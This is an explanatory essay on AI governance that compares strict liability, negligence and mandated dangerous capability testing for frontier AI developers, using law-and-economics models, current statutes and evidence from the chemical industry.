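# Strict liability as a substitute for mandated dangerous capability testing

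## What strict liability and required testing each ask of a developer

One proposal for governing artificial intelligence is to use strict liability instead of mandated dangerous capability testing. Companies that build the most capable AI models would pay for the harm those models cause, however careful the companies had been. Supporters expect this prospect to make developers look for dangers and hold back risky models without a regulator ordering them to. The main alternative is a law requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before any harm occurs. The debate concerns a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose most powerful general-purpose systems are known as frontier AI. It draws on older work in law and economics about when lawsuits control risk well and when safety rules do better.

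### Paying for harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money, even if the two have no contract. For example, a cyclist knocked down by a delivery van can sue to recover the hospital bill. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone, including AI developers, already owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. In the United States, judges make most tort law, and each state has its own version.

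Under negligence, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A van driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable, but if the driver was going slowly, watching the road, and skidded on ice that nobody could have seen, the cyclist bears the loss. Courts look to statutes and industry custom to decide what care was reasonable, so a developer that skips a safety practice its rivals follow gives a claimant good evidence of negligence.

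Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one causes even if one took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a nearby dynamite blast and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner must pay whatever precautions they took, because their activities are abnormally dangerous, meaning that they stay highly risky despite care. The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as the exception, mainly for especially dangerous activities. He also notes that a court applying strict liability needs to establish only the harm and who caused it, whereas negligence also requires the court to work out how much care was right and how much the defendant took. Whether judges would class frontier AI as abnormally dangerous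 is uncertain.

Products liability covers makers and sellers of goods whose defects injure people. If one kettle leaves the factory with a loose handle and scalds its buyer, the maker generally pays even if its inspections were excellent. If the complaint is that the whole design is unsafe, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to a negligence test. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe products liability, often called "strict", more accurately as a mix of strict and fault-based rules that varies from state to state. They also report that American courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

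A claimant who wins receives damages. Compensatory damages cover the claimant's losses, such as the cyclist's hospital bill, missed wages and bicycle. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. Courts have traditionally awarded them only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, so a haulage firm might have to pay them if it sent out a lorry knowing that the brakes had failed.

### Testing before harm

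A dangerous capability test checks whether a model can do something that enables grave harm, such as help build a bioweapon. Evaluators may ask the model graded laboratory questions or see whether it can break into a mock computer network. They may also give two groups of novices the same task, one group with the model and one with only the internet, and compare how far each gets. To measure the model's underlying ability, they often use a version without trained refusals. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since the model may have failed only because the evaluators prompted it badly.

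A law that mandates dangerous capability tests must specify who runs them (the developer, an outside firm, or a government institute) and when. Testing usually happens shortly before public release, but METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, considers this inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes up that criticism and adds that the public then discovers whatever the tests missed. The law must also define what result counts as dangerous, such as the model giving a person with basic training substantial help in making a known pathogen, and what happens after such a result. The developer might have to report it, add safeguards and test again, or keep the model off the market. Without a required consequence, testing would still produce useful information, but the developer could release the model anyway.

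A hypothetical case in van der Merwe and colleagues shows how these rules differ. A company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and within months a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Under a testing mandate, the company broke the law on the day it released the model, whether or not a worm ever appeared. Under negligence, the victims must show that releasing the model without a proper evaluation or safeguards was unreasonable. Under strict liability, the company pays if its model caused the damage, and it would pay the same if it had run and passed every known test.

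Strict liability does not require a developer to test. It requires the developer to pay for harm after it occurs, and any testing beforehand is the developer's choice, made to reduce the chance of having to pay. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, distinguishes regulation, where officials ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm occurs, from negligence, where a court examines conduct only after harm has occurred. Strict liability also applies only after harm. The claim that it can replace a testing mandate is therefore a prediction about how companies will behave.

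### What the law requires now

Of the three main statutes on frontier models, only the EU AI Act requires testing as such. Article 55 obliges providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer runs the evaluation, and the Act sets no score above which a model is too dangerous to sell. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers and commits them to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

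California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessments they carried out. The law prescribes no particular test or threshold, so the developer's own framework largely determines how demanding the duty to test is. The law also penalises developers that fail to report critical safety incidents, but, as *The Conscience Fallacy* notes, it creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

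New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it follows the Californian model. It requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents, but does not prescribe capability tests. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours under the New York law.

Substituting strict liability for required testing would therefore mean giving up an existing, though loose, rule in Europe, but not in the United States, where legislators have yet to write one.

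### Three claims under one name

People who say that liability can do the work of regulation may mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The strongest claim is that making developers strictly liable would fully replace testing rules. Few people defend it explicitly. Weil (2024) comes closest, in one step of the argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He grants that some safety rules would clearly be worth their cost, but says that these are practices AI companies "are also very likely to follow" if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. If that is true of capability testing, a mandate adds little except paperwork. If it isn't, because a company can gain by not knowing what its model can do, the argument for full replacement fails, even if liability works well for other precautions.

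Weil's phrase "practices that AI labs are very likely to follow" is a forecast, and he offers no evidence that it holds for testing.

Weil's considered position is more modest. He thinks liability should be the main instrument, with others covering what it misses. He observes that developers impose risks on outsiders without bearing the cost. Liability makes them bear it, and leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the technology best. It also rewards companies for inventing new safety methods, whereas rules can only require methods that already exist. His hardest case is uninsurable risk, where the harm would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. There he would have courts award punitive damages after a near miss, an incident that caused harm the company can pay for but could easily have been a catastrophe. He concedes that liability leaves gaps, including election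 interference, theft of models by foreign states, and some effects of publishing a model's inner workings for anyone to copy. He allows that direct rules may be necessary for some of these, but he does not list a general duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

Van der Merwe and colleagues, to whom Weil was replying, defend liability as a way to fill gaps in regulation. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation, but American regulation was scarce and lawsuits were available. Once proper rules arrive, they would keep liability as a supplement, because it gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. They are therefore wary of a broad liability shield, which frees a company from some liability if it meets set conditions, because a shielded company has less reason to go beyond those conditions. They are also undecided about how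 much of the liability should be strict. AI has externalised benefits, which are gains to society for which the producer is not paid, and a developer that pays for all the harm but is paid for only part of the benefit may hold back too much. Weil would address this problem with subsidies.

Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since taken a firmer line in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He defended negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over AI, but concluded that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate properly, so on this view liability cannot replace testing rules.

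### Shavell's four factors

The general dispute over liability and regulation is forty years older than its AI version. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two by four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer would escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The rest of the discussion applies these questions to AI developers.

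The case for liability is stronger when a company understands its activity better than officials do, because liability lets the company choose its own precautions. AI developers know their models better than any agency does, but they may not know the dangers, which are new and poorly understood. They can also be wrong in a predictable direction. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the situation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the most optimistic bidder wins and overpays, because the companies keenest to release models may be those that most underestimate the risk. Capability tests also produce knowledge that neither developers nor officials have yet, so comparing what each side knows today does not settle who will do the testing.

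Ability to pay is the factor that counts most obviously against liability. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that this can be true of large firms as well as individuals. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent harms that exceed its assets. A testing rule applies to developers regardless of their assets, though a fine for breaking it is also limited by what the developer can pay.

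A developer is more likely to escape suit when victims can't tell who hurt them. Shavell sees liability's use of victims' knowledge as one of its strengths, and someone hit by rubble knows about the blast. But a person whose bank login was stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which developer's. When harm is spread thinly over many people, few of them have enough at stake to sue. A large biological attack would draw attention, but tracing it to one model could still be difficult.

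Regulators and companies spend money on compliance every year, whether or not harm occurs, while courts spend it only after something has gone wrong. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* considers tort law the better instrument for very improbable events. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Avoiding annual compliance costs also matters less when the improbable event is a catastrophe, because a few million dollars of testing each year would be a small amount to spend on guarding against it.

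Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies had, broadly, been sensible to use liability for the typical tort and direct constraints for activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. A model that could help to cause mass deaths looks much more like the hazardous group. Weil argues for an exception on the grounds that nobody yet knows which rules would make such a model safe, and that punitive damages and compulsory insurance can address the problem of developers being unable to pay in full for the harm they cause.

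## How strict liability changes what a developer spends on safety

Weil's forecast that liable developers would take sensible precautions without being told to comes from a standard model in the economics of law. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) sets out the model for accidents that victims can do almost nothing to prevent, such as a burst water main that floods a basement. Victims could likewise do almost nothing to prevent an attack with a bioweapon that an AI model helped to build.

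### The accident model

Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if the accident happens. The expected loss is p(x)L, and the total cost to society is

x + p(x)L

The best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss from accidents. Spending more on care is worthwhile as long as each extra dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. In Shavell's example, an accident causes a loss of 100, and there are three levels of care. With no care, the probability of an accident is 15%, so the total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

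An injurer who never has to pay for accidents spends nothing on care, because care costs money and brings no return. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both its own care and every loss it causes, so its private cost is also x + p(x)L. It minimises that cost by choosing moderate care, and it can do so without being told which level is best and without the court knowing.

The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical AI developer whose model, if released untested, has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. Spending $40 million on tests and safeguards would cut that chance to 0.4%, and spending another $30 million would cut it to 0.2%.

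| What the developer buys | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Tests and safeguards | $40 million | 0.4% | $40 million | $80 million |
| Tests, safeguards and second round | $70 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $90 million |

A strictly liable developer buys the package, because it saves $60 million in expected damages for $40 million. It declines the second round, which would cost $30 million and save only $20 million. That leaves a 0.4% chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is the right result under the model. If someone wants mandatory testing because they find that remaining risk unacceptable, they are rejecting the model's goal, and would do so even if liability worked perfectly.

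### Known precautions and new ones

If courts knew the figures in the table, a negligence rule would also lead a developer to buy the package. A court would find that reasonable care included it, so a developer that bought it would owe nothing, while one that skipped it would face the full $100 million in expected damages. (The package would have prevented six in ten such disasters, so a claimant could show that it would probably have prevented the one at issue.) Spending $40 million to avoid $100 million is an even better bargain than strict liability offers, so negligence can give a developer a stronger incentive to take a precaution that everyone knows about.

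The weakness of negligence liability is that the claimant has to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask only whether an AI company used well-established safety practices. A company that did so would owe nothing for harm from the remaining 0.4% risk, so reducing that risk would not lower the damages it pays.

This matters most for research. After buying the package, the developer might consider spending $10 million on a project with an even chance of producing a new monitoring method. The method would cost $5 million to run and would cut the remaining risk from 0.4% to 0.1%, saving $30 million in expected damages. A strictly liable developer would fund the project, because success would be worth $25 million and an even chance of success is worth $12.5 million. Under negligence, the project would save the developer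 nothing. The new method might even be unwelcome, because courts could start to expect everyone to use it. Cristian Trout warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers and their clients may resist safety improvements for this reason.

Strict liability still rewards the company that invents a method only for its own savings. If four rivals copied the method and each saved $25 million, it would be worth $125 million to the five companies together. A project with the same odds but a cost of $20 million would be well worth funding for the group, but no single company would fund it. Trout thinks AI safety research is prone to this problem because the costs come first and the results are ideas that others can copy. Weil accepts the point and suggests prizes, subsidies and government research funding. A testing mandate would not solve this problem, since it can only require existing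 methods.

Negligence also has an advantage that the model leaves out. A claimant who must prove fault has to investigate how the company made its decisions, and the findings can harm the company's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found this threat deters companies more than damages do. He doubts that easing the burden of proof would weaken this deterrent much, because claimants would still look for evidence of bad conduct to win larger awards.

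### Whether to release at all

Besides deciding how carefully to release its model, a developer decides whether to release it at all, which economists call a choice of activity level. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by counting the benefits people get from their activities as well as the costs of accidents. In a negligence case, a court can judge whether a driver was speeding, but, as *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out, it does not ask whether the driver's mileage was socially worthwhile. Careful drivers therefore make some trips whose expected harm to others exceeds their benefit.

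Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Suppose the extra miles impose $3 of expected harm on pedestrians and the view is worth $1 to the driver. Under negligence, a driver who drives carefully pays nothing for that risk, so he takes the long route. Under strict liability, the long route costs him $3 on average, so he is better off taking the short one.

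Releasing a model is the AI developer's equivalent of taking the trip. Suppose the model in the table would earn $70 million before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer buys the $40 million package, releases the model and keeps $30 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $40 million in damages, so it would lose $10 million and doesn't release the model. That is the right decision if the model's total benefit would be $70 million. If the public would gain much more from the model than it pays for it, strict liability has blocked a useful product.

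A $40 million charge would not stop a developer from releasing a flagship model that it expected to earn billions. It could affect less profitable decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy and run it. Liability would greatly reduce flagship releases only if the expected harm also ran into the billions.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for generally refusing to apply strict liability to common activities, however dangerous. On his reasoning, the case for charging developers for the risk would not weaken as powerful models became widespread.

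Weil relies heavily on the activity-level argument. He observes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts don't ask whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects them to be equally reluctant to ask whether a company should have built a certain kind of model. In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil went further and argued that negligence "has no purchase" when harm comes from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because the court can name no reasonable precaution.

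Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce can itself be negligent. Courts have taken this view of other activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the British judge Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where doing so unavoidably creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

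These cases show that a court applying negligence can hold a developer liable for a plainly reckless release. Borderline releases are harder to judge. In the $70 million example, the court would have to estimate the model's benefits and remaining risk precisely enough to tell that the release fell $10 million short. Under strict liability, the developer makes that calculation instead. The advantage of strict liability over negligence is therefore greatest for borderline decisions and smaller for reckless gambles with many lives, which are the main reason for wanting a testing mandate.

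### What developers know and what regulators know

Weil prefers a price on harm to a rule because developers know their own technology best. For a second developer with a much weaker model, the $40 million package would save only $10 million in expected damages. A mandate that covered both companies would make the second waste $30 million, whereas under strict liability only the first would buy the package. A regulator could exempt weaker models, but it would need to know where to set the threshold. Weil expects even capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax.

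He considers a tax less suitable than liability for the same reason. Governments can tax carbon emissions because they can measure them and estimate the harm each ton does. Nobody can measure how much danger a decision at an AI company adds, but when harm occurs, investigators can often trace it to a particular system.

Weil also argues that liability continues to reward improvements after a product's release, whereas a company that has won a regulator's approval has less reason to keep looking for them. He adds that liability works without prior agreement about the size of the risk, which is useful because experts disagree widely about it. He lists testing before release as one measure that liable companies could choose, along with safety research, changes to a model's design and a period of internal use.

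Strict liability does not require society to agree on the risk, but it makes the decision depend on the developer's own estimate. If the true risks are 1% without the package and 0.4% with it, but the developer believes that both are a tenth as large, it values the package at $6 million and declines it. Knowing how it trained its model may not help the developer much with this estimate, because the chance of a biological attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what else they would need. A government may know more about those factors. Testing could improve the estimate, but a developer might prefer not to know the risk.

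### How much error the incentive can absorb

In economic models, liability produces the right amount of care under idealised conditions. Trout's list of these conditions includes perfectly rational actors with perfect information, no market failures and courts that work as intended. In the example, the package is worth $60 million to the developer only if it estimates the risk correctly and expects the victims to sue, win and be paid in full. The package is worth less if the developer underestimates the risk or expects to pay less, and the developer won't buy it once its value falls below $40 million.

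Fairly small errors in estimating liability can stop a developer from buying the safety package. A developer that underestimates the risk by a fifth values the package at $48 million and still buys it. If it also expects a one-in-five chance of escaping liability, the value falls to $38.4 million and it declines. Such errors are much less likely to rule out cheap precautions. If a $5 million test achieved the same reduction in risk, even a developer that counted only a tenth of the true expected damages would pay for it. Liability is therefore more likely to produce inexpensive tests than costly safeguards or long delays.

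Errors can also lead to too much care. The basic model assumes injurers are risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is no worse to them than a certain loss of $100 million. Managers who dread a huge judgment would spend more on safety than the model predicts.

Ramakrishnan thinks the assumption that managers act in rational self-interest is strongest for sophisticated companies, and that the stakes are enormous enough to make even imperfectly rational companies respond. But he worries that strict liability would give the more cautious people inside them less influence. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best testing practices will help protect them in court. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so more of the decision falls to executives and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk.

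### Racing and overconfidence

Trout argues that errors in the frontier AI industry mostly lead to too little care about catastrophes. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance, so a reader might discount the paper's conclusions somewhat. But the mechanisms it describes come from older research on other industries.

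Competition encourages some kinds of safety. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so developers work on the problem even without the threat of a lawsuit. Preventing a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders wins few customers, and the work takes time. If the $40 million package delayed release by two months, it might lower the developer's chance of being first to market by five percentage points. If being first is worth $2 billion, the delay costs another $100 million. The package would then cost $140 million and save $60 million, so the developer would skip it.

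Most of that extra $100 million is not a loss to society, because a rival makes the sales instead. The developer's private cost of care is now much higher than society's, so the basic result no longer holds. Making every rival strictly liable does not fix this, since each still gains by being first. Larger damages could fix it. If $25 billion were at stake instead of $10 billion, the package would save $150 million in expected damages, and the developer would buy it, provided it could pay the $25 billion. A testing mandate deals with the race more directly because every developer it covers has to wait, though developers in other countries might still get ahead.

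Some evidence suggests that racing affects testing. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed dangerous capability tests or ran them only after release. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI. Their complaint, as Ramakrishnan recounts it, alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed.

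Even if the allegations are true, the company had little reason to expect strict liability, so they don't show how it would have behaved under that rule. Evidence from other industries on whether competition reduces care is mixed. Trout cites one study that found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and later work that contradicts it.

Start-ups have a further reason to hurry, because a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors and close. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms take too little care when poor profits are the main threat to their survival, but may take too much when the main threat is liability. Trout places many AI start-ups in the first group. Consistent with the model, other studies have found that firms with low operating margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries.

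Overconfidence is harder for liability to correct, because a developer weighs damages by its own estimate of how likely they are. Psychologists have found that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and a developer that does so will ignore damages of any size. Trout adds that technology founders are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and that the industry has not yet had a major accident to learn from. Managers may also expect to leave before a rare disaster happens.

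The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge a model's danger. If five companies independently assess the same kind of dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one will release it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it applies even when everyone means well. The threat of damages does little to deter the company that makes the mistake, because it does not expect to cause harm. A required test could stop that company whatever its founder believed, as long as the test detected the danger and the law barred release after a bad result. Weil agrees that developers may release dangerous models by mistake despite the risk of liability. He proposes requiring them to buy insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to judge the risk before release.

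## Whether liable developers would test or avoid finding out

A developer or its insurer can weigh an AI model's danger only if someone has looked for it. The accident model assumes that the injurer already knows how likely an accident is and how much each precaution would help. The developer of a new AI model knows neither at first, and dangerous capability tests are one of its main ways to find out. Whether strict liability can replace a testing mandate therefore depends on whether a company that must pay for harm is better off knowing about the danger beforehand.

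### Why a liable developer would pay for a test

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) gives the formal argument that liable developers would test. It shows that strict liability leads injurers to acquire as much information about risk as is best for society, because an injurer who pays for every precaution and every loss gains exactly what society gains from learning which precautions are worth taking.

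Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. If the model has it, there is a 10% chance that someone will use it to cause $10 billion in harm. Safeguards costing $200 million would cut the chance of harm from a dangerous model to 1%. A $5 million test would show whether the model has the capability. Assume for now that the test is always right.

| What the developer does | Test | Expected cost of safeguards | Expected damages | Total |
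|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with no test or safeguards | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Adds safeguards without testing | $0 | $200 million | $10 million | $210 million |
| Tests, and adds safeguards only if the model is dangerous | $5 million | $20 million | $10 million | $35 million |

Adding safeguards without testing would cost the developer $200 million and save it only $90 million in expected damages, because nine times out of ten the model would be harmless. If the developer tests first, it spends the $200 million only if the model is dangerous, which leaves it $65 million better off than releasing with no precautions. The public also benefits, because expected harm falls from $100 million to $10 million.

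Liability directs spending on testing, like spending on other precautions, towards the models that most need it. In this example, the test pays for itself if the chance of danger is above about 0.7%.

A test has no financial value to the developer, however, if the result could not change what it does. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion and the developer expects to earn $3 billion from the model. If it knew the model was dangerous, it would expect to pay $1 billion in damages. The safeguards would reduce that by only $900 million, so it would not add them. It would still release the model, because the expected earnings exceed the expected damages. It therefore has no financial reason to run the test, although a government might badly want the result.

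Shavell's result also requires that the developer pay for the harm whether or not it has tested. If developers that don't test are less likely to pay, they have a reason to avoid testing.

### How a test record can raise the bill

Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery. A developer's test reports would be among the first documents a claimant requested. A report that the model can help design a pathogen makes it easier to prove that the model contributed to an attack. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan calls this a perverse incentive not to test. He adds that a company that happens to find a warning sign has reason not to weigh it carefully, disclose it or investigate further.

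Suppose claimants who have a test record can prove 90% of the time that the model caused the harm. A developer that tests, and adds safeguards when it needs them, then expects to pay $34 million: $5 million for the test, $20 million for safeguards and $9 million in damages. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $100 million multiplied by the chance that claimants can prove their case without a record. It saves money by not testing whenever that chance is below 34%.

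If the chance were 20%, for example, a developer that skipped the test would expect to pay $20 million, saving $14 million. The total cost to society, counting the test, the safeguards and the harm, would rise from $35 million to $100 million.

Larger awards could make this problem better or worse, depending on what triggers them. If juries doubled the damages only when a record showed that the developer had known of the danger, testing would cost it $43 million in all, and it would choose not to test whenever claimants' chance of success without a record was below 43%. If courts instead doubled the damages for every developer whose model caused the harm, whether or not it had tested, that threshold would fall to about 22%. Traditional punitive damages depend on malice or recklessness, so they tend to penalise knowledge. But a jury might be lenient towards a company that found a danger and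 spent $200 million addressing it, and punish only one that ignored what its tests found.

### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Chemical manufacturers have faced a similar choice for decades. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American tort law penalised them for studying the long-term effects of their products. To sue successfully, a worker who develops cancer years after handling a solvent needs research linking the solvent to the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but it can usually avoid liability by doing none, because neither the worker nor the government is likely to do it instead. If the manufacturer does the research, it may produce evidence against itself, and courts do not reliably protect it even if its testing programme is exemplary.

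Her main evidence is a 1984 survey by the US National Research Council, which found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 chemicals in commerce not covered by special rules for products such as drugs or pesticides. Companies had tested chemicals made in large quantities no more often than the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that liability leads companies to test, since selling more of a chemical exposes more people and should raise the expected damages.

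Companies had done far more testing where the law generally required it before sale. The share with no toxicity information was 25% for drug ingredients and 38% for pesticide ingredients. It was 56% for cosmetic ingredients, most of which needed no approval, so testing rules can't explain the whole difference. Even with these rules, only 18% of drug ingredients had enough data for a complete health assessment.

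Tort law was one of several causes of the ignorance. Testing a chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, and consumers tended to assume products were safe whether or not anyone had tested them. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that splitting design work among departments could lead officials to assume someone else had checked for hazards. Managers could also expect to change jobs before any cancers appeared.

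Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, reports that many companies have also delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that claimants depend on. AI developers have similar power because they decide which outsiders may study an unreleased model.

Ignorance may protect an AI developer less well than it protected a chemical company. Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. A family that finds months of chatbot conversations on a dead relative's phone knows which product was involved, although it must still prove that the conversations caused the death. Experts with access to the model could also run the test the developer skipped after the harm, whereas long-term studies of cancer in animals take about two years. Everyone would notice a biological attack, but it could be harder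 to trace to a model because investigators might never recover the attacker's computer.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to learn what their models can do. Toxicity does not help sell a solvent, but many customers want a model that is better at biology or at finding flaws in software, and other people could use the same abilities to cause harm. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, so in that case the company was not avoiding knowledge of a dangerous ability. The commercial motive is weaker for questions whose answers would not help sell the model, such as how far it would help a novice to make a pathogen, or whether its safeguards would stop a determined criminal.

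The chemical evidence therefore shows that the incentive to stay ignorant can shape an industry, but not how strong that incentive would be under strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, where damages would be larger and the cause often easier to identify.

### Whether negligence gives a better reason to look

Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove that the company acted unreasonably, so developers have one less reason to fear a test report. Ramakrishnan thinks this only partly solves the problem, because evidence of bad conduct could still lead to punitive damages and would probably lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of award, but he thinks this would have a serious drawback, because compensation alone may do too little to encourage care. Abolishing punitive damages would also remove the tool Weil relies on for uninsurable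 risks.

He argues that strict liability makes the problem worse in another respect. Because fault is irrelevant, proof of causation is more valuable to claimants, and the company has more to lose by creating it. His example is a developer that must choose between keeping a model on its own servers and publishing the weights. If it keeps the model on its servers, it can log what users do. If it publishes the weights, a hacker can run the model privately, and the victims will struggle to show which model the hacker used. The riskier form of release therefore protects the developer better against a lawsuit. Strict liability leaves nothing to offset that advantage, whereas under negligence the developer must weigh it against the risk that a jury will find the release unreasonable.

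The earlier example shows both effects. Suppose a court applying negligence would accept the test and the safeguards as reasonable care. A developer that did both would owe no damages, so its total cost would be $25 million instead of $34 million. A developer would save money by not testing only if claimants then had less than a 25% chance of winning against it. But those claimants would have to prove that skipping the test was unreasonable as well as that the model caused the harm.

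If plaintiffs could prove causation 30% of the time, a strictly liable developer would not test. A developer facing negligence would test only if courts found the failure to test negligent in at least five out of six of those cases. Negligence therefore encourages testing more than strict liability does when testing is an established duty, and may encourage it less when the duty is in doubt. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that standards for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, nevertheless expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing, as he says it has in computer security.

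Claimants who rely on a missing test must also show that it would have made a difference, for instance by leading the company to add a safeguard that would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this is too hard to prove for models whose inner workings nobody understands, and counts the difficulty as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning would suit an untested model well, but the developer could still argue that the model would have passed the test.

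Ramakrishnan concludes that neither rule solves the problem, because any duty to compensate victims gives companies some reason to avoid creating evidence that victims could use. He finds this especially troubling in AI, where society relies on the companies to discover the dangers. Regulators can also demand tests or disclosure from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, but he thinks American AI developers largely lack this pressure. In 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

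His argument establishes an incentive, and he warns against treating AI companies as purely self-interested. Leading developers already run dangerous capability tests even though they can be sued for negligence, so fear of creating evidence has not stopped them from testing altogether. It could still affect how thoroughly they test, what they write down and whom they tell, which outsiders would find much harder to observe than whether they test at all.

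### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can discourage companies from producing information before an accident but still force information out afterwards. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) opens with the 1990s, when doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for medical mistakes, even though the change would have made it easier for patients to win. Insurers usually paid the damages, but they could not restore a doctor's reputation after a trial about incompetence.

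Customers, regulators and employees can learn about a defendant's conduct from a negligence trial, and customers and employees may then take their business or labour elsewhere. A strict liability trial reveals much less. Jacob and Shapira therefore see the information from negligence suits as a public benefit, and they question the common view that new and dangerous technologies should fall under strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants would still look for misconduct to win larger awards. This would reduce the difference, but only if those awards remain available.

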